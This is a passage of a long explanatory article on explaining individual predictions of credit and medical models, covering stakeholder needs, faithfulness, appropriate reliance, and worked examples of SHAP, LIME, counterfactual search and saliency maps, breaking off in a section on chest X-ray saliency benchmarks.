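# Explaining single model predictions in lending and healthcare: what explanations are for, what they achieve and where they mislead

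## What is an explanation of a single prediction, and who needs one?

An explanation of a single prediction is an account of why a statistical model gave a person a particular score. Lenders use such models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and hospitals use them to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, and a research field called explainable AI (XAI) tries to explain what they do. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) dates the field's present form to 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme to fund it.

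A 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account applies for a bank loan, and the bank refuses her because its model scores her application too low. (Her figures come from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.) In a hospital, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray that seems clear to her, but a model's output beside it on the screen gives a 0.77 probability of pneumonia. She has a few minutes to decide whether to treat the patient, who may well ask her why.

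### From features to a decision

A model's inputs are called features. A loan applicant's features include age, income and account balance. An X-ray's features are the brightness values of its many pixels, none of which means anything by itself. Günther and colleagues write a person's features as a list of numbers x₀, and the model as a function f that turns the list into one number, the score f(x₀). The bank picks a threshold t, lends if f(x₀) ≥ t and refuses otherwise.

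Suppose the applicant scores 0.62 and the bank's threshold is 0.70. Another bank with the same model and a threshold of 0.60 would lend to her. So the answer to "why did you refuse me?" depends partly on her features and partly on where the bank set its threshold, but explanation methods treat the threshold as fixed. The doctor has no fixed threshold. She sees a score of 0.77 and has to weigh the risk of missing pneumonia against the risk of prescribing a needless course of antibiotics.

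These models learn which features were associated with repayment or disease in past records. An explanation of the score therefore describes the model and may be a poor guide to what causes default or illness.

### One prediction or the whole model

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes global interpretability, knowing the model's general patterns, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan. It suggests that someone looking for bias wants global interpretability, while someone who needs a justification wants local interpretability. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature can matter a great deal across all applicants but hardly matter for one of them. The reverse can happen too.

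Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, describe a patient who learns that a certain test result is important to the model's diagnosis but knows that she never had the test. This general account of the model may be correct, but she learns nothing from it about her own case. Ploug and Holm think that most current tools have this defect, and they discuss the widely used method LIME as an example. They seem to be wrong about LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues built to explain one prediction at a time, but the problem does arise wherever a hospital offers a general account instead of an individual one.

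### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

A lender that wants to give reasons can use an interpretable model, whose calculation is simple enough for a person to follow. The standard example is a short points score, which adds points for income and subtracts points for late payments. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a motive for building its models with logistic regression, which works from a weighted sum of features.

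Alternatively, the lender can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate procedure to generate an explanation of each prediction, called a post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, give each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Counterfactual explanations describe a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Saliency maps are heatmaps that show which regions of an image the prediction is most sensitive to.

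A lender that uses a simpler account to explain a complex model post hoc gives up no predictive accuracy. But Afroogh and colleagues argue that the account cannot match the model in every respect, because if it did, the model would not have been a black box to begin with. The account is therefore either wrong somewhere or of unknown accuracy.

A model labeled "interpretable" isn't necessarily easy to understand. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that researchers should test the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" as they would any other. The terms are also used loosely. According to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretable models, and vice versa.

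### Who asks, and what for

Refused applicants have the clearest aims. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) list three: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what they could change to get a different result next time. In their example, the lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one at £45,000. This explanation doesn't show how the model works internally. It can help with all three aims, though unevenly. An applicant who actually earns £50,000 can see that the lender has the wrong figure, but one who suspects that the model treats people like her unfairly learns very little that would help her challenge it. Lipton sets a stricter standard for contestable reasons, which is that someone should be able to show that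 they are false, and there should be a way to change the decision if they are. The law requires lenders to disclose less than applicants would like to know, for instance in the adverse action notice that follows a refusal in the United States.

A doctor wants to know right away whether to follow a particular prediction, and so does a loan officer who can overrule the bank's model. Neither needs an explanation every time. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, one clinician would open the explanation if the model's risk level clashed with their own impression of the patient, but probably not otherwise. A 2024 review of interview research, *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, found the same pattern across many studies. It also reports that some clinicians accept the retort that doctors are black boxes too and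 can hardly explain their own diagnoses.

Patients want a part in the decision. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and found a preference for explainable AI and for decisions led by physicians. Because they used a convenience sample, the direction of the finding is more reliable than any exact percentage. A far smaller study, *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, found that 31 of 42 participants thought it important for a provider to explain how an AI result led to a decision. These participants wanted a person to explain the decision, which an attribution score would not do.

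Ploug and Holm trace patients' questions to three sources, arguing from the concept of explanation rather than from interviews. A patient may want certainty before a big decision, may be surprised ("my neighbour has the same symptoms and her doctor told her it was something else"), or may suspect that something went wrong. A surprised patient needs to know why the diagnosis was this disease and not another, which the usual methods often do not show. A patient who suspects a mistake may need to know who built the model and whether anyone tested it on similar patients. A second opinion might help either of these patients more than such information would.

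Developers, auditors and regulators look for faults in the model. They can spend hours on an explanation, while a doctor has minutes, and they care about a single prediction mainly for what it reveals about the others. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical model whose training data included patient ID numbers that correlated strongly with the diagnosis. That fault is hard to spot from accuracy figures but easy to spot in a list of influential features with "patient ID" near the top.

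### The same explanation for different people

These purposes clashed badly in an intensive care unit in Zurich. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) questioned 112 clinicians and developers during the design of a tool that predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia. This condition is a loss of blood supply to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. The developers believed that clinicians had to understand the model, so they put Shapley values (the attributions behind SHAP) on the screen, including a heatmap of how each laboratory value raised or lowered the predicted risk over time.

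The clinicians found this unhelpful. "I am not a mathematician," said one senior physician. He or she wanted to know what the team had done for the patient on the day the risk was high, and whether mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the skull, would reduce it. Another doctor saw that a high white cell count had raised the score and wondered whether that was a random correlation. Finding unfamiliar patterns like this was much of the developers' reason for using machine learning, but it gave clinicians at the bedside a reason for doubt that they had no time to resolve.

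A "what if" function would have been worse for the doctors here, because the model had learned only correlations. A clinician could lower the patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in the tool and see the score fall, but lowering it in the patient might not reduce the actual risk. The same query is informative and harmless for a developer who wants to see how the model responds to its inputs.

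This evidence comes from one hospital and one system, but *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about explanations for an image model. Experienced gastroenterologists did not find the explanations ready for clinical use, while the researchers thought they were valuable to developers.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

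The Zurich doctors judged the model by whether its results made clinical sense. That test is natural but risky to apply to explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a saliency map of the chest X-ray highlights the lower right lung, and the doctor looks again and thinks she can see a faint shadow there. The map is plausible, but her medical knowledge cannot tell her whether the model arrived at 0.77 because of that area. Even a faithful map would not show which feature of the area mattered.

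Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it believing they know how the model reached its prediction. People also give such explanations for their own decisions. Lipton points to admissions officials who attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality", explanations that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what the model used, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, yet every highlight would misreport what the model had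 used. People also can't judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation.

They also argue for judging how faithful a method is for particular models and cases, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will always fail on some input. There is no settled way to measure degrees of faithfulness. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

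A faithful explanation can also mislead if the reader infers too much from it. In Günther and colleagues' example, the bank tells the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000. Suppose the model would accept her with that balance if nothing else changed. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then will not matter. Neither assumption is safe with a complicated model, and she cannot tell what sort of model the bank uses.

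### Why more trust is not the goal

Much of the early enthusiasm for explanations was about trust. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, imagined a doctor who sees a prediction of flu along with the symptoms behind it, with sneezing and headache counting for flu and the absence of fatigue counting against it. She could then use her medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction. They cited findings that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. This is evidence that explanations persuade people, but not that they help people accept the right recommendations.

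Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that many systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation. They thought the need arises when people cannot fully write down what they want from a system, as with safety or fairness. They also thought researchers were judging interpretability largely by whether they knew it when they saw it. The two asked for experiments with real users on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses.

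Lipton doubted that "interpretability" has a single meaning, and he asked what it means to trust a model. If trust is confidence that the model performs well, then good accuracy figures are enough and an explanation adds nothing. He thought it more useful to ask which cases the model gets right. People lose nothing by handing decisions to a model that errs only where they would err too, but they should keep supervising one that errs where they would have been right.

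Engineers who study automation already distinguished trust from reliance. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for a model's advice means how far the output changes what someone does. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since a person may trust a system and have no time to use it, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Both too much trust and too little do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

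In an invented version of the X-ray case, the model is right on 90 of 100 films, the doctor working alone is right on 85, and both are wrong on 3. If she always follows the model, she gets 90 right. If she follows it only on the films where it is right and she would be wrong, she gets 97. An explanation that merely raised her trust in the model might move her from 85 to 90. That looks like success, but she would now be wrong on the 7 films that she would have read correctly alone and the model got wrong. Convincing explanations of wrong advice can have this effect, and *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 study, reports that it is called the "white box paradox".

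The sensible aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model where it does better than the person and not following it where it does worse. This is close to the definition in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Following the model where it does worse is over-reliance, and ignoring it where it does better is under-reliance. Other researchers ask only whether the advice was correct, which works for yes-or-no diagnoses but poorly for estimates, because a model that is somewhat wrong can still be more accurate than the clinician. In Nicolson and colleagues' study of dating pregnancies from ultrasound images, the model was off by 9.4 days on average and the unaided clinicians by 23.5.

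Asking people how much they trust a model does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. They found only 22, and these had no agreed measure. Participants in 20 of the 22 were novices, so those experiments are weak evidence about doctors and loan officers.

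## How are explanations of single predictions computed?

Most explanation methods change the feature values entered into the model for a person and record how the model's score changes. They differ in which changes they try and how they summarise the results, so two methods can give different numbers for the same person even when both are applied correctly.

An invented loan model with two features is enough to show this. L is 1 if the applicant has a recent late payment and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if she has high debt and 0 otherwise. The model estimates her risk of default, in per cent, as

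f(L, D) = 10 + 20L + 10D + 15LD

and the lender refuses credit at 35 or more, so a high score is bad here.

| Late payment (L) | High debt (D) | Risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 55 | refuse |

The applicant has both, so her risk is 55. Because the table describes the model completely, nobody would need an explanation method for it, but every method's result is also easy to work out by hand.

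Statisticians call the last term an interaction. Its 15 points count only when a late payment and high debt occur together. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, uses a model of the same form to show why this matters. Without the interaction, the split would be clear, with L accounting for 20 points and D for 10. The interaction's 15 points belong to both features, so a method that gives each feature one number has to divide them somehow.

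### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. When this method is used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the person's score and the score of a reference case.

The reference is an applicant with neither problem, whose risk is 10, so the gap is 55 − 10 = 45. We then add the applicant's features to the reference case one at a time. If the late payment comes first, the risk rises from 10 to 30, and adding the debt takes it to 55, so L adds 20 and D adds 25. If the debt comes first, the risk rises from 10 to 20 and then to 55, so D adds 10 and L adds 35. The Shapley value of each feature is its average over the two orders, which is 27.5 for L and 17.5 for D.

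For a model with d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values. The second bracket is what feature i adds to that set. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, every such share is one half.

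The contributions sum to the prediction minus the reference. In any single ordering, the steps take the score from 10 to 55, so they sum to 45, and averaging each feature's steps across orderings preserves that total. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to predictions, and proved that it is the only way of giving each feature one number that satisfies local accuracy and two further properties. The first is that a feature counted as missing gets zero. The second, consistency, is that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set.

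This theorem is a good reason to prefer Shapley values once v is chosen, but someone still has to choose v by deciding what it means for a feature to be absent and which people to compare against. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the attributions.

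Shapley values also don't show the interaction separately. They split its 15 points equally, adding 7.5 to L's own 20 and 7.5 to D's own 10. A model with no interaction, 10 + 27.5L + 17.5D, would produce the same explanation for this applicant. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) offers SHAP interaction values as a remedy. These give one number for each feature alone and one for each pair, which for this applicant would be 20 for L, 10 for D and 15 for their joint effect. The drawback is length, since 20 features have 190 pairs.

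### Compared with whom?

The loan model has three kinds of accepted applicant, and any of them could serve as the reference.

| Reference | Its risk | Share of L | Share of D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 45 |
| High debt only | 20 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Late payment only | 30 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If the applicant and the reference have the same value for a feature, that feature gets an attribution of zero, because swapping the values doesn't change the prediction. So the main reason for the refusal is her late payment when she is compared with the first two references and her debt when compared with the third, even though she and the model are the same in all three rows.

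The choice of comparison group can change the ranking of features in realistic credit models too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and examined an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 per cent of her available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to her score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed, but her use of revolving credit contributed most when she was compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average. *Do not explain without context* (2021) likewise computed SHAP values for one credit applicant against all applicants, those who had repaid and those who had defaulted, and the ranking of the features depended on the group.

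The method can use a group as the reference by comparing the applicant with each member and averaging the results. If 60 of 100 accepted people had neither a late payment nor high debt, 20 had only a late payment and 20 had only high debt, the late payment (L) would get 23.5 and high debt (D) would get 15.5. These sum to 39, the difference between the applicant's risk of 55 and the group's average of 16.

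The obvious choices of comparison case have drawbacks. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly compare a refused applicant with someone who has the best or nearly the best value on every feature. They think the median might be more reasonable, and that applicants would be best served by the nearest case that the model accepts, although the lender would then be comparing each customer with a different case. The average applicant may not be someone the lender would accept. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018), the model gave the average applicant a 59 per cent chance of being high risk and a person with no credit history a 100 per cent chance. Comparing a refused applicant with either would largely explain why she differs from other people the lender would refuse.

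### Filling in the absent features

Using a group as the reference requires a further choice if features tend to occur together. Suppose that 80 of 100 past applicants had neither problem and 20 had both. Their average risk is 19, and SHAP divides the remaining 36 points.

One approach fills in an absent feature from the whole group, regardless of the applicant's other features. If only the late payment is known, the debt is low in 80 cases and high in 20, so the average risk is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 55 = 35. If only the debt is known, the average risk is 27. The late payment (L) then gets 22 points and the debt (D) gets 14. The other approach fills in the absent feature only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Everyone with a late payment also had high debt, and vice versa, so knowing either fact alone puts the risk at 55, and each feature gets 18 points.

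Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the first approach interventional and the second observational. The interventional numbers reflect the greater weight the model gives to late payments. Computing them requires scoring people with one problem but not the other. No such people appeared in the data, and a model may behave oddly on these cases. The observational numbers reflect the data, in which the two problems are indistinguishable, and can even assign importance to a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, but observational SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it correlated with features the model did use.

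They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In their lending test, they trained a model on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced the top ten, one by one, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the test intervenes on the model's inputs, but it is also close to what a refused applicant wants to know. A test on leukaemia data aimed to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response, and the observational ranking found more of them. For explaining a lender's refusal, the interventional version seems the better choice.

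The scale also matters. Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. This changes little on the loan model. L gets 1.47 of the 2.40 gap, or 61 per cent, the same share as before.

### What SHAP costs

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features. This takes 4 evaluations for the loan model, 64 for a model with six features and over a million for one with 20. Using a reference group multiplies these counts by the size of the group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. One remedy is to group features so that there are fewer subsets. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and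 utilisation as a single block, which also avoids inventing a person whose utilisation contradicts her balance.

Otherwise, the usual method is sampling. The simplest version averages over random orderings, and halving its error takes four times as many orderings. Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, fits a linear formula to the outputs for a sample of subsets and generally needs fewer evaluations. On the loan model, it requires the formula to give exactly 10 for the reference and 55 for the applicant, then minimizes the sum of squared errors on the two remaining cases. The result is again 27.5 and 17.5, with an error of 7.5 on each of those two cases.

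*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) and *ShapleyOG* (2026) reduce computation by using a symmetry. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's output for each set of features and its output for the complement of that set. In the loan model, the two Shapley values must sum to 55 − 10 = 45 and differ by 30 − 20 = 10, so they are 27.5 and 17.5. ShapleyOG chooses each new subset based on earlier results, and the symmetry lets it reach the same estimate with half as many observations. It beats simpler samplers when each evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. Explaining one applicant's prediction then takes several minutes.

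Lenders and hospitals that use models made of decision trees can often use Tree SHAP, a much faster method that Lundberg and colleagues introduced. It follows the branches of the trees and computes exact values in time that grows only modestly with the size of the model. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that explaining every case in their kidney disease data, with 333 features and 10,745 visits, would have taken almost two days of processor time with general-purpose sampling, and over three years for the interaction values. However, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that for many neural networks, and for some classifiers built from trees, even computing Shapley values with a single fixed reference is intractable.

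### LIME

SHAP starts from a gap and divides it. LIME instead looks for a simple formula that imitates the model for cases close to the applicant, and then reports that formula's coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. Describe the person by features that can be switched on or off. For an image, these are patches of similar pixels, and switching one off means greying it out.
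2. Create a sample of altered cases by switching off a random selection of the features.
3. Run the model on each altered case.
4. Give each case a weight that falls with its distance from the person, exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear formula that makes the weighted squared errors small while using at most K features.

The loan model has only four possible cases, so sampling is unnecessary. With the four cases weighted equally, the best linear formula is 6.25 + 27.5L + 17.5D. Its slopes match the Shapley values only because there are two features; with more, the two methods usually give different values. LIME also does not guarantee that its numbers sum to the prediction, and here the formula gives the applicant a risk of 51.25 instead of 55.

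To make the fit local, as the method's name requires, cases closer to the applicant must count more. Suppose the weight halves with each changed feature, so that the applicant counts 4, the two cases with one problem count 2 each, and the case with neither counts 1. (The exponential formula gives these proportions when σ is about 1.2.) The best fit becomes 3.33 + 30L + 20D, which is off by 1.67 for the applicant and by 6.67 for the case with neither problem. Both slopes have risen because, near the applicant, a case with one problem usually has the other too, which adds the extra 15 points. With a very narrow neighbourhood, the slopes approach 35 and 25, the amounts by which her risk would fall if she got rid of one problem and kept the other.

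So L's coefficient can be anything from 27.5 to 35 depending on σ, and nothing about the applicant or the model determines which σ is right. The user must also choose the measure of distance, the number of samples, K and the features to switch on and off. That last choice can rule out the correct explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches cannot reveal that the model relies on the tint, because the tint covers the whole photograph.

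Because LIME samples altered cases at random, a second run on the same applicant can give different coefficients. Thirty yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations, of which LIME might sample 5,000. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, attribute the variation between runs to the random sampling and to settings such as the kernel width. Their method picks the altered cases that should reduce uncertainty most, and it reports a margin of uncertainty for each coefficient. Standard LIME reports no such margin, although a user can check how well its formula fits the sampled cases.

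LIME runs the model once for each sample. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples, while explaining a prediction from a large image network took about 10 minutes. Nair and colleagues object on more basic grounds to using LIME for refusals, because the nearest applicant the lender would accept may differ greatly from the refused applicant, and a formula fitted to cases close to the refused applicant may not hold for someone so different.

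### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation gives no feature a share. The search for one aims at the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

In the loan model, a search can find counterfactuals by trying the alternatives. The applicant's risk is 20 without the late payment and 30 without the high debt. Both are under 35, so there are two valid counterfactuals: "if you had no recent late payment, we would have accepted you" and the same sentence about debt. Changing both features would also work, but it changes more than necessary. Both sentences are true, but each leaves out a feature that mattered. Wachter and colleagues make this point about discrimination: a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

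Counterfactuals depend on the lender's threshold, which SHAP and LIME don't use. If the lender refused everyone at 25 or more, clearing the debt would no longer be enough, and only removing the late payment would be a valid counterfactual. The Shapley values would still be 27.5 and 17.5. Subtracting attributions from the score is also not a way to find counterfactuals. Subtracting the debt's 17.5 points from 55 leaves 37.5, which suggests she would still be refused, but the model would give her 30 without the debt and the lender would accept her.

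Most models have too many possible inputs to try them all. Wachter and colleagues therefore search for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual input, y′ is the score she needs and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises missing the target score and the second penalises large changes. The search raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. It resembles training a model, except that the model stays fixed and the input changes. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so they start it from several random points. They keep the best result and can show the others as alternatives.

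The main choice is the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. They measure this variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the feature's values from their median. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to read than ones that change every feature slightly.

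Their tests on law school data show how much the result depends on the distance measure. A small neural network predicted students' first-year grades from their college grade average, their score on the LSAT admission test and their race. For one Black student with a grade average of 2.4 and an LSAT score of 28.5, they searched for the nearest input with an average prediction. Ordinary squared distance gave a white student with an LSAT score of 29.4 and a grade average of 4.8, which is above the usual American maximum of 4.0. The suggested distance kept the grade average at 2.4 and gave a white student with an LSAT score of 35.8. Both results changed the student's race, which revealed that the model used it.

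The search can assign impossible values to features that can only be 0 or 1, such as the race of −0.4 it gave the same student. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. Their distance formula also fails on the loan model if most applicants have no late payment, because it divides by the median absolute deviation of L, which is then zero. The lender would then have to decide how large a change a late payment is compared with a high debt.

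Searching for a counterfactual takes little computation when small changes are enough to alter the prediction. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 210 ways to change one or two of them. The search takes more computation when the lender wants several different counterfactuals or wants to rule out changes that no applicant could make.

### Similar past cases

A counterfactual describes a person who may not exist, but a lender or hospital can also show real people from the training data who resemble this one, along with what happened to them. For the refused applicant, these would be past borrowers with both a late payment and high debt, and if the model's estimates are accurate, about 55 in 100 of them defaulted. A reviewer can see which cases the prediction rests on, and whether there are 2,000 of them or 12, but not which feature mattered. The user has to choose how to measure similarity.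 For models made of decision trees, Sudjianto and Burakov describe using the fraction of trees in which two records end up in the same final group, so that people count as similar when the model treats them alike. MAPLE, one of the methods in Sarpong and Commey's survey, combines this idea with LIME's by using trees to weight real training cases and then fitting a linear formula to them. Comparing each new applicant with past records takes little computing, but the lender has to keep those records and can't reasonably show one customer another's file.

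### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows the number for each pixel of an X-ray as a colour on the image, because a table of those numbers would be useless to a doctor.

The simplest kind of map uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The map marks the pixels where a tiny change in brightness would move the prediction most. If L and D in the loan model could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient would be 20 + 15D for L and 10 + 15L for D. For the applicant these are 35 and 25, the same numbers that LIME approaches as its neighbourhood shrinks. Gradients measure sensitivity and don't divide the risk between the inputs. Each of these two includes the whole interaction, so they sum to 60, which is more than her entire risk.

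Gradients take little computation, since a neural network can compute all of them in one backward pass, the step used in training to adjust the network. But they can miss important features. If a model's predicted probability of pneumonia is already so close to 1 that slightly dimming one patch of the image barely changes it, the gradient for that patch is close to zero, however much the patch contributed to the prediction.

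Integrated gradients, another method in Sarpong and Commey's survey, deals with this by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. In the loan model, the gradient for L rises from 20 to 35 along the path from the clean record, and the gradient for D rises from 10 to 25. The averages are 27.5 and 17.5, the same as the Shapley values. The calculation takes between 20 and 300 steps. For images, the reference must be an image too, and many programs use a black one. That is a questionable choice for X-rays because air-filled lung is dark, so it barely differs from the reference and gets little credit even if the model relies on it.

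Grad-CAM works with larger regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids called feature maps, each showing where the network found one kind of pattern. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the pneumonia score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these into a single weight for the map, αₖ. It then adds up the maps Aₖ in proportion to their weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

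heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one map responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −0.2. If a cell has a value of 3 in the first map and 1 in the second, its total is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3, and it lights up. A cell with only rib edges gets a negative total and stays blank. The doctor therefore sees only the evidence for pneumonia.

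In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the grids were 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. The software enlarges and smooths the map to fit the image, which makes it look more precise than it is. But the map is specific to the prediction. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, plain gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal for each label. The user chooses which prediction to explain and which layer to take the maps from, though earlier layers worked less well.

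Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward one. The older method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops, which takes a separate run for every position of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods produced very similar maps. In a separate test, they drew boxes around the highlighted regions in a standard set of photographs and checked them against the labelled objects. The error rate was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent for plain gradients, a modest improvement. This test measures whether the map finds the object, which is not quite the same as whether the network used it.

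## When does a post-hoc explanation misdescribe the model?

One way to test whether a heatmap depends on the network or only on the photograph is to damage the network and see whether the map changes.

### Heatmaps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, working back layer by layer from the output until all were random. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained another network to memorise them. It reached over 95 per cent accuracy on those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their medical example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these gives the same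 map as one trained on the true diagnoses, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, gave the same maps however many layers they randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The maps from these two methods look crisp and sensible, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which needs no model or training data.

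After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the integrated gradients map. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, so the bird shows through whatever the gradients are. Anyone judging these maps by eye could therefore have taken them for real explanations. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, stopped matching those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

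Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. But the change shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights in some way, and they may still mark the wrong regions.

### Heatmaps that mark the wrong place

With medical images, researchers can compare a saliency map with where a radiologist sees disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) did this for seven methods and ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others outlined it separately to measure human performance. The study measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, which is how often the map's hottest point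 fell inside the standard outline.

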